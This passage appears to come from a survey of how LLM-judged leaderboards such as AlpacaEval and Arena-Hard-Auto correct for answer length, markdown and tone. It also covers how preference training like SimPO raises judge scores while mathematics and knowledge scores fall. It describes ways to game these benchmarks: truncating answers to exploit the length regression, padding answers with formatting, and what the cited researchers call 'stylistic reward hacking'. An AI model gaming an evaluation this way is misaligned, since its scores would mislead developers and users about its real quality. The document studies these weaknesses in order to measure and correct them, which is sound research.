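Proprietary models generally rose. The three long entries at the bottom of the table lost eight places each, although their scores fell by less than five points, because many competitors gained ten points or more. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. GPT-4-0613, Snorkel's entry and Contextual's entry finished within half a point of each other, and Guanaco-13B, near the bottom of the board, dropped twelve places when its score fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

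One would expect this pattern if some open models had benefited from the judge's preference for length. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open model that wrote shorter answers, gained ten points from the correction, so it did not simply penalise open models.

The correction does not show why an entry's answers were long, because a deliberate instruction to write at length affects the regression in the same way as an unnoticed side effect of training. Snorkel had asked for a length adjustment, so it probably did not plan to exploit the lack of one. The falls in rank are evidence that length raised the entries' scores, but only weak evidence that anyone intended it to.

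### Cutting answers short

A correction that compensates for short answers creates a new way to game the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues tested this by truncating nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long.

Most of the answers in this set were fragments, so its raw win rate was only 3.7%. The entry lost whenever its answer was short and won whenever the lengths matched, so the regression estimated a very large length effect. It therefore predicted that the entry would win far more often if all its answers matched the reference in length. Without protection against this, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, which gave the entry credit for answers it had never submitted.

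The maintainers responded with regularization, a penalty on large values of φ. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to length only where the model term can't account for them. This reduced the score of the truncated answers to 12.2%, which is still more than three times their raw score. According to Dubois and colleagues, the penalty is weak enough to have almost no effect on entries that don't game the benchmark.

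This attack would not have helped anyone climb the leaderboard. GPT-4-0613, the lowest-ranked GPT-4 version among the leading entries, had a length-controlled win rate of 30.2% with unaltered answers, higher than the 25.9% the attack reached without the protection. The attacker also has to know which answers beat the reference, though anyone can find this out by running the public judge. The test matters because it shows that the corrected score can rise without the submitted text getting better. Researchers later found that short constant answers could also gain from the correction.

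### Other ways to correct for length

Before settling on the regression, Dubois and colleagues tried two simpler methods that members of the AlpacaEval community had proposed.

The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the entry's answer is longer than the reference and one for those where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length, so longer answers reduce the score. A logistic function worked best.

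| Method | Points gained by truncation | Variation across verbosity prompts | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Balancing is very easy to exploit. If an attacker truncates most of a model's answers, the truncated ones all fall into the "shorter" group, and the "longer" group may contain only a handful of strong, intact answers that still determine half of the score. Even without an attacker, a model that nearly always writes longer answers than the reference leaves too few answers in the "shorter" group for a stable estimate.

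Normalization, which divides the win rate by a function of length, did surprisingly well and resisted truncation better than the regression. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression because it performed slightly better on the other measures and, unlike normalization, preserves the rule that two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

Hu and colleagues proposed AdapAlpaca, an alternative that matches answers by length instead of correcting the win rate statistically. It uses reference answers from GPT-4 Preview in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each entry's answer with the reference from the same range. For example, a 512-word answer is compared with a reference of 400 to 600 words.

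Hu and colleagues' study with human participants compared both methods on GPT-4 Preview's answers to three prompts.

| Prompt | People, usual reference | People, length-matched reference | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AdapAlpaca's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

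Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled win rate with people's votes against the usual reference. They find gaps of 24, 7 and 17 points and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This is an unfair test of the correction, which is meant to estimate the win rate between answers of equal length. Compared with the votes of people who saw length-matched references, which are a better standard, the length-controlled win rate was 5.6 points too high for concise answers, 1.9 too low for detailed ones and 9.5 too low for the third prompt, which is still a substantial error. The regression apparently removed some of the credit that people gave to the better prompt, whereas AdapAlpaca's judge stayed within about one point of the human votes in all three cases.

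AdapAlpaca needs new judgments, while the regression can reuse old ones. Its length ranges are also wide, so a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. Entrants can exploit this by writing answers near the top of a range. If GPT-4 Preview writes worse at some lengths than at others, they can also aim for the lengths where its references are weaker. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the references are equally good at every length.

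*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of 1,024 tasks taken from real users' conversations, uses a much cruder rule. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, can rate an answer as much better than, slightly better than or equal to another. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer, the rule turns the win into a tie. An answer rated much better keeps its win regardless of length. The developers tried several values of K and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human votes, but visitors to the leaderboard can set their own.

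The rule is easy to understand, but it made little difference to agreement with human ratings. Across 14 models, adding the penalty raised the Pearson correlation, which compares scores, from 0.973 to 0.976 and lowered the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, from 0.978 to 0.974. A submitter can avoid the penalty by keeping answers no more than 500 characters longer than the opponent's.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct the scores of reward models instead. For each answer, they estimate the average reward of other answers with a similar length and subtract it. They fit the curve of reward against length with locally weighted regression, a smoothing method that doesn't assume the curve's shape in advance, whereas AlpacaEval assumes a tanh curve. The correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points on RewardBench,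 which tests whether reward models identify the better of two answers. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every character raised it by 2.2 points. Results for individual models ranged from a one-point loss to a nine-point gain, and the models with the strongest length bias improved most. Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models to rank 184 models from the AlpacaEval board and report that the corrected rankings agreed better with GPT-4 and with people.

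Their method explicitly assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average, so any systematic difference in reward between long and short answers must be bias. Corrections for length can easily leave this assumption unstated. Where longer answers really are better, the subtraction removes quality along with bias.

### How well the corrected scores match human votes

The main evidence for AlpacaEval's correction is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues report that the correction raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic benchmark they knew of. They bootstrapped the comparison, which covers 38 models, and obtained p-values of 0.07 for the improvement over raw AlpacaEval and 0.06 for the advantage over MT-Bench, both just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

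In April 2024, LMSYS found a much lower correlation of 0.908 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, slightly below MT-Bench's 0.913 and Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.941. It compared only the 20 highest-ranked Chatbot Arena models that were also on AlpacaEval, and used only votes on English conversations. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the group's paper with the same comparison, gives slightly different figures of 0.919 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.899 for MT-Bench and 0.932 for Arena-Hard-Auto. The order of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench reversed, so differences of one or two hundredths between benchmarks mean little.

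The gap between 0.98 and 0.908 looks large, but most of it can come from the choice of models. Without ties, the Spearman correlation of two rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The denominator grows quickly with *n*, so the same errors lower the correlation much more in a short list than in a long one. Solving for *d* gives the typical error in places, calculated here as the square root of the average d².

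| Comparison | Models | Spearman correlation | Typical error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, raw | 38 | 0.94 | 3.8 places |
| Dubois and colleagues, length-controlled | 38 | 0.98 | 2.2 places |
| LMSYS, length-controlled | 20 | 0.908 | 2.5 places |
| *WildBench*, raw | 14 | 0.960 | 1.1 places |
| *WildBench*, length-controlled | 14 | 0.924 | 1.6 places |

A correlation of 0.98 over 38 models and one of 0.908 over 20 both correspond to ranking errors of a little more than two places, so the two results are compatible. An error of two places matters to a developer whose model competes near the top, and a correlation of 0.98 makes it easy to overlook.

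*WildBench* gives less support to the claim that length control improves the ranking. On its 14 models, the correction lowered AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.960 to 0.924, but among the top six it raised the Pearson correlation from 0.865 to 0.892. The human ratings covered only difficult English prompts, and with 14 models a few changes in rank can account for the whole drop in Spearman correlation. Neither these models nor LMSYS's 20 include the Snorkel and Contextual entries, for which the correction had mattered most. Both comparisons can therefore show whether the correction harms the ranking of ordinary models, but not how well it handles models that had gained from length.

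Spearman correlations also ignore how confident a benchmark's rankings are. LMSYS therefore devised a stricter measure that awards a point when a benchmark confidently ranks two models as people do, deducts one when it confidently ranks them the other way, and awards nothing when it can't separate them. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 81.2%, compared with 26.1% for MT-Bench and 89.1% for Arena-Hard-Auto. AlpacaEval did worst of the three on the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.07 for Arena-Hard-Auto. After the length correction, AlpacaEval separated models well but sometimes overstated the confidence of its rankings.

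The human ranking is an imperfect standard for a length correction, because the people who vote may also favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and mention that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to factual accuracy. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) measured the preference for length by adding the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the Chatbot Arena ranking. It divided the difference by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for more when added to an answer of 20 tokens than to one of 500, whereas AlpacaEval's formula treats both cases alike.

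The logistic regression's coefficient for length was 0.267, or 0.249 when it also adjusted for markdown. With a coefficient of 0.267, one unit of the normalised length difference raises the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 57%. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th place to 15th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th. The votes previously used to validate AlpacaEval's correction therefore also favoured longer answers, the kind of preference the correction removes.

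Removing the effect of length brought AlpacaEval closer to the human ranking, perhaps because the judge overvalued length more than the voters did. In that case, removing the effect entirely could leave a smaller error than keeping it. AlpacaEval also compares every entry with one unusually wordy reference model, whereas Chatbot Arena compares each model with many others, some of them terse. The higher correlation suggests that the corrected ranking is closer to the voters' preferences, but it can't confirm that the correction recovers quality at equal length, since the voters were not comparing answers of equal length.

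LMSYS warns that its own adjustment, a regression on past votes, also cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. The group planned randomized trials that would vary length directly.

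## Formatting, tone and style control

AlpacaEval's regression adjusts only for length, but a model can also change its formatting and tone without adding information. Most chat models write in markdown, plain-text marks that chat windows display as headers, bold text and lists. They also have habits of tone, such as praising a question before answering it. Judges are sensitive to both, and in 2024 Arena-Hard-Auto added a broader correction called style control.

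### The same answer with and without bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers that differed in a single feature. They had seven open models answer questions from Chatbot Arena, picked 200 answers that contained the feature, and removed it from a copy of each. A judge that ignored the feature would choose the original about half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and two open models built to grade answers chose the original, counting a tie as half a win.

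| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 88.8% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 97.3% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 77.8% | 34.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 75.0% | 27.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 85.0% | 28.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, favoured the original for all six features. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer separately, showed no preference for or against lists and tended to favour answers without links, but it chose answers with bold text almost every time.

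These percentages show how consistent a preference is, not how strong. If two answers are otherwise equal, a judge with only a slight preference for bold text will still pick the bold one most of the time. Leaderboard answers also differ in content, which may matter far more. However, Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with weaker content, so the preference can sometimes outweigh a difference in content.

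People share some of these preferences. Zhang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in preferred and rejected answers, using about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval. They conclude that both people and GPT-4 favor bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, that GPT-4 usually favors them more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favors emojis and links. This comparison is weaker evidence than the paired test because it doesn't hold length constant. The answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer on average, and longer answers have more room for every feature.

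Adding a feature such as references to an answer can lower its score. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) appended genuine references on the general topic to a model's Arena-Hard-Auto answers, and the model lost 49% of its score. When they instead chose references to match GPT-4's own answers and spread them through the text, the model lost 48%. The judge, GPT-4o mini, often called the citations unnecessary. So although GPT-4 Turbo favored answers with links in Zhang and colleagues' test, an entrant won't necessarily gain by pasting in sources.

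### A preference from a few hundred examples

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatted answers. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset graded by GPT-4, and deleted the examples that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The pair counts below are calculated from the percentages.

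| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to give an eight-billion-parameter reward model a clear preference for lists, and about five hundred were enough for bold text. These pairs are unusually effective because they differ only in formatting. Ordinary preference pairs also differ in content, so the same number of them would probably have less effect. The experiment can't show how GPT-4 Turbo, a different model, acquired its preferences.

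Deleting formatted examples is a poor way to reduce a reward model's bias towards formatting. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from an unfiltered dataset, they lost 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method split the reward into a part for quality and a part for format, and penalised correlation between the quality part and the number of bold words or list items. It reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the difficult comparisons.

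### The style-control regression

A leaderboard that uses a commercial judge can't retrain it, so Arena-Hard-Auto corrects the scores instead. Li and colleagues took the method from Chatbot Arena, where LMSYS had first applied it to human votes. For each answer, the software records four features:

- the length in tokens
- the number of markdown headers per token
- the number of bold elements per token
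- the number of list elements per token

Chatbot Arena's original version used plain counts for the last three. Dividing by length keeps a long answer from counting as heavily formatted just because it is long.

For each feature *k*, the software compares answers A and B with the formula

z_k = (f_k(A) − f_k(B)) / (f_k(A) + f_k(B)),

where f_k is the value of the feature. It then rescales the results so that the features are comparable. GPT-4-0314, the reference model, averages 423 tokens. Against an answer of that length, a 606-token answer gets a length difference of 0.18 before rescaling, and an 834-token answer gets 0.33. If the reference answer has no headers at all, the formula gives a value of 1 whether the entry has one header or twenty.

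In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two models' strengths, β_A − β_B, then becomes

β_A − β_B + Σ_k γ_k z_k.

Each coefficient γ_k measures how much a feature sways the judge. The software fits all the β and γ values together to best predict the recorded verdicts. It then leaves out the style terms and converts each β into a win rate against GPT-4-0314. The adjusted score therefore estimates how often the judge would prefer the entry if both models' answers had the same length and density of markdown.

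AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each entry, whereas Arena-Hard-Auto uses one set of style coefficients for all entries. Both regressions estimate these effects from variation within each entry's answers.

In Chatbot Arena's human votes, length mattered far more than markdown. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the voters' apparent preference for lists was evidently a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Omitting any other feature from a regression can likewise shift its effect onto the measured features that tend to accompany it.

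### Telling models how to write

Li and colleagues tested style control by trying to raise scores with instructions. They told three models to explain things in as much detail as possible, use as much markdown as possible, never use markdown, or be chatty. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and the software computed each score with and without style control.

| Model and instruction | Average tokens | Score without style control | Score with style control |
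|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash**, no instruction | 729 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Detailed | 1,035 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| Markdown | 793 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| No markdown | 574 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Chatty | 808 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B**, no instruction | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Detailed | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Markdown | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
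| **GPT-3.5 Turbo**, no instruction | 323 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| Detailed | 416 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Markdown | 328 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| No markdown | 269 | 18.0 | 30.4 |
| Chatty | 286 | 17.1 | 27.3 |

Without style control, the detailed versions of all three models and the markdown version of Llama beat their unmodified models. Only Llama's nine-point gain from detail is large. The leaderboard's margins of error in this range are about two to three points, so Gemini's gain of 1.4 and the markdown version's gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. With style control, no variant beat its unmodified model.

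Llama's markdown version comes closest in the experiment to isolating the effect of formatting, because its answers were almost exactly as long as the ordinary ones. They had more than twice the density of bold text and three times the density of headers, yet the judge gave them nearly the same score. Style control then lowered the markdown version's score by 10.0 points and the ordinary version's by only 2.8. Either the heavy formatting had been making up for weaker content, or the regression penalized the markdown version for an advantage it had never received.

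Removing markdown lowered scores more than adding it raised them. Llama lost 7 points and Gemini lost 17, but both also wrote shorter answers. After the adjustment, Gemini's plain version was still 13 points behind, so the instruction may have made the content worse too.

All three chatty versions scored below the unmodified model before the adjustment, and they were still 14.0, 2.2 and 5.9 points behind after it. GPT-4 Turbo favoured an affirmative tone in Zhang and colleagues' test, but that test kept the rest of the answer the same. An instruction to be chatty can change everything the model writes.

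Li and colleagues conclude that style-controlled scores "cannot be gamed via manipulating response length or markdown usage". The table supports this for the four one-sentence instructions they tested, but they did not try the harder test of training a model to maximise the adjusted score. The absolute scores should also be read with care, because the unmodified Llama scores 44.5 here and 55.7 on the main leaderboard in the same paper.

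### What happened to the leaderboard

LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2023), the benchmark's code repository, shows the November 2024 leaderboard with and without style control. The Berkeley group later ran its leaderboards under the name LMArena.

| Entry | Average tokens | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 |
| o1-preview | 1,193 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
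| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 869 | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Yi-Lightning | 875 | 81.5 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 541 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 |
| Claude 2.0 | 295 | 24.0 | 36.6 |

After the adjustment for style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, and OpenAI's o1-mini fell from first to fourth. GPT-4-0613 had trailed the slightly older GPT-4-0314 by 12 points, but the adjustment left the two nearly level, so style apparently accounted for most of that gap.

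To show that style control improves the ranking, Li and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena's votes on hard English prompts, which they had also adjusted for style. Style control raised the Spearman correlation over 20 models from 0.949 to 0.986. However, the 0.949 comes from comparing unadjusted judge scores with adjusted human votes, which puts the unadjusted scores at a disadvantage. With neither side adjusted, the correlation is 0.967. The increase from 0.967 to 0.986 reduces the typical error from about 1.5 places to one. On LMSYS's stricter measure, which counts only confident rankings, the result is 98.6% whether both sides are adjusted or neither is.

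Li and colleagues also found that the adjustment reduced the Pearson correlation between a model's score and its average answer length from 0.364 to 0.193. They intended a decrease, but the right value is unknown because better models may have good reasons to write more.

### Style against correctness and safety

Feuer and colleagues use "style" in a broader sense that includes wording and tone. They rewrote Arena-Hard-Auto's judging instructions to define five criteria and had the judge give a verdict on each one before an overall verdict. They left the criteria unranked and told the judge not to favour longer answers. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how closely the evaluated models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores.

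| Criterion | Average Pearson correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues infer that judges implicitly give style and completeness the most weight. The correlations alone can't establish this, because the criteria overlap. Factor analysis looks for common causes behind several ratings. When they applied it to 12,000 GPT-4o judgments, they found that style, completeness and correctness all depended about equally on one factor. A judge's overall preference for an answer could therefore have raised all three scores.

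The judge's definition of style favoured varied vocabulary and a friendly tone, and penalised long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries, so heavy markdown should not have earned a high style score. Yet the top model in the experiment, a version of Llama 3 8B that ranked above GPT-4, began one answer with "What a fantastic idea!" and continued with headed sections full of lists. Feuer and colleagues call this behaviour "stylistic reward hacking".

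They obtained more direct evidence by altering this model's answers and having GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, limited vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a sarcastic tone far more than a factual error, but the two changes differed greatly in size. The researchers altered one fact per answer, which in a long answer may be a single sentence, whereas the sarcastic version mocked the reader throughout. Answers written under the instruction to be concise also lost helpful tips and code comments, so part of their lower score may reflect missing content. The experiment shows that one serious error can lower an entry's score very little, but it doesn't establish how much weight the judge gives tone relative to accuracy in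 general.

Human graders make similar choices. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench to measure substance without a judge. It combines existing tests with known answers and contains 152,380 items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then compared models before and after DPO. The table gives the changes in points for three sets of initial training data.

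| Initial training data | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose every time, while world knowledge fell slightly. Win rate and accuracy have different units, so we can compare the directions of these changes but not their sizes. The Magpie model became safer, so style may not explain all of its rise. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error.

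### What the adjustment misses and what it may take away

Style control removes only the effect of the features it counts. Arena-Hard-Auto's version does not count emojis, exclamation marks, links or tone, all of which affected GPT-4 Turbo's judgments in Zhang and colleagues' test. It also doesn't correct for factual errors that the judge misses. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains that Chatbot Arena's maintainers later added controls for emojis and for sentiment, which they rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Controlling for more features leaves fewer ways to game a score, but an entrant can still look for a feature that isn't counted.

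Controlling for more features also increases the risk of removing merit from the scores. Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts are mostly technical, and numbered steps serve someone installing a database better than a paragraph does. If numbered answers win for that reason, the regression still attributes the wins to the list and subtracts them. It also discounts any necessary reasoning in the long answers of o1-mini, which lost 12.7 points. Arena warns of the same problem with tone, since positive sentiment may correlate with better answers.

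The maintainers' case for style control holds even if style has some value. LMSYS describes one model that is accurate but terse and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, well-formatted answers, and argues that no single number can settle which is better. It presents style control as a way to see substance and style separately. This argument is reasonable for a public leaderboard, because a developer can easily add markdown to a model's answers without improving the model. Like AlpacaEval's correction, the adjustment needs no extra grading.

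Feuer and colleagues go further and want researchers to support broad claims with tests that have known answers. They also want the judge's instructions to state its criteria, though they acknowledge that developers could then optimise for those criteria instead.

Arena-Hard-Auto's software can adjust scores for length, markdown or both, which lets readers see how much each contributed to an entry's score. EvalScope, a separate evaluation toolkit, runs the same 500 prompts but does not support style-controlled win rates, so its scores still include whatever an entry gained from formatting.

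## Training models towards the judge's preferences

Scores kept rising after AlpacaEval began correcting for length. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the best entry after the reference model was Claude 3 Opus, with a length-controlled win rate of 40.4%. By the end of the year, five community entries had passed 75%. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page that reproduces the leaderboard file of 27 December 2024, lists them with their raw and length-controlled win rates.

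| Entry | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMoA + gemma-2-9b-it-WPO-HB | 78.5% | 77.6% | Merges several answers from the WPO model below |
| Shopee SlimMoA v1 | 77.5% | 75.6% | Combines answers, judging by its name |
| Blendax.AI-gm-l6-vo31 | 76.9% | 69.1% | Unclear |
| gemma-2-9b-it-WPO-HB | 76.7% | 77.8% | Preference optimization |
| SelfMoA + gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 75.1% | 72.0% | Merges several answers from a model trained with preference optimization |

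At least three of these entries used a Google model with only nine billion parameters. In July 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 57.5% with length control and 51.3% without.

Long answers do not explain the new scores. A length-corrected score is usually higher than the raw score when the entry's answers are shorter than the reference model's, and Blendax's corrected score was almost eight points higher than its raw score. The entries whose construction is known relied on training with preferences like the judge's, merging several answers, or both.

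### Whose preferences the models learned

The SimPO model began as Gemma-2-9B-it, an open chat model from Google. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had Gemma write up to five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, used the reward model ArmoRM to decide which answers were better, and trained Gemma to favour those. Snorkel had earlier followed much the same steps, with PairRM in place of ArmoRM.

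SimPO is a simplified version of DPO. It scores an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, |y| is the number of tokens and β is a scaling constant. Training maximises

log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ ),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, σ the logistic function and γ the lead that the preferred answer should have.

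Every extra token lowers an answer's total log probability, so SimPO divides by the answer's length, |y|. Otherwise, training must inflate the probability of long answers whenever the preferred answer is the longer one. When Meng and colleagues trained one Mistral model without the division, the average answer grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The Gemma model trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, compared with 51.1% for the original Gemma, and its answers averaged 1,833 characters, about 200 fewer than the reference model's.

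Meng and colleagues also trained smaller Mistral and Llama models on labels from three sources. Each cell shows the scores before and after SimPO. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Starting model | Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
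| Mistral-7B, base | GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 8.4 → 21.5 | 1.3 → 16.6 | 28.1 → 22.2 | 60.1 → 59.2 | 40.4 → 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 6.2 → 22.0 | 3.3 → 23.4 | 46.3 → 31.5 | 64.9 → 64.0 | 45.3 → 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | 17.1 → 32.1 | 12.6 → 21.0 | 40.5 → 35.3 | 60.4 → 60.5 | 66.8 → 68.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 26.0 → 44.7 | 22.3 → 33.8 | 68.7 → 50.7 | 67.1 → 65.6 | 51.7 → 60.7 |
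| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ArmoRM | 26.0 → 53.7 | 22.3 → 36.5 | 68.7 → 55.7 | 67.1 → 66.5 | 51.7 → 63.9 |

Labelling the training data with ArmoRM instead of PairRM raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval score by nine points. Meng and colleagues also changed some training settings, but the scores of models trained with DPO rose by almost eight points too, so the labels probably account for most of the gain. The choice of labels mattered more here than the choice between SimPO and DPO, which changed the score by four to six points.

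One explanation is that ArmoRM's preferences are closer to GPT-4 Turbo's, and another is that ArmoRM is a better judge of answers. The last three columns support the second explanation, because the model trained on ArmoRM's labels also did better than the PairRM version on mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness. Both explanations could be true, since a reward model that agrees more with people will usually also agree more with a good judge.

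Training the Llama model on ArmoRM's labels more than doubled its AlpacaEval score but barely changed its MT-Bench score, which went from 8.1 to 8.0 with GPT-4 as the judge and from 6.9 to 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. Meng and colleagues attribute such small differences to MT-Bench having few questions and grading answers one at a time.

The other Gemma model was trained with weighted preference optimization. For each prompt, *WPO* (2024) took five answers from Gemma and one from GPT-4 Turbo, ranked all six with ArmoRM, and trained on the best and the worst. Gemma could therefore learn to imitate some answers from the judge's own model family.

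Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) built the leaderboard's format into their training. Their method, *Arena Learning*, simulates Chatbot Arena contests, has an AI annotator decide the winners, and uses the results to keep improving a model. Such a method doesn't need AlpacaEval's questions to produce a model that does well with a similar judge.

### Tuning for the score

Developers can also raise a score by training many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores highest. Meng and colleagues stress that every method they tested needed careful tuning, and they used only automatic metrics during development. The ranges they list for SimPO allow 48 combinations of settings, compared with 12 for DPO.

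Some of the benefit of selection is luck. The standard error of an AlpacaEval score is about 1.4 points for the best Llama models tested. If a developer picked the highest scorer among 48 equally good versions with independent errors, its score would on average be about three points above its true level. The actual inflation should be smaller, because all versions answer the same 805 questions and share much of the error. Inflation of this size can decide a close contest for first place but is too small to explain a rise of 20 points.

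Selection can also favour versions that have become worse at something the leaderboard doesn't measure. After Meng and colleagues released their Llama model, users reported that it had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers investigated by training it with different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. The mathematics and MMLU tests in this table included no worked examples.

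| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The version in the third row gained almost 19 points on AlpacaEval and lost only 1.5 in mathematics. The released version gained another nine points on AlpacaEval, but lost a further 20 in mathematics and seven on MMLU. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen the released version. These declines may overstate how much knowledge the model lost, since MMLU fell by only half a point when the test included five worked examples. Some of the decline probably came from a change in how the model responded to questions without examples.

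Meng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added a term to the training objective that keeps the model close to ordinary training on good answers. The term raised the model's GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

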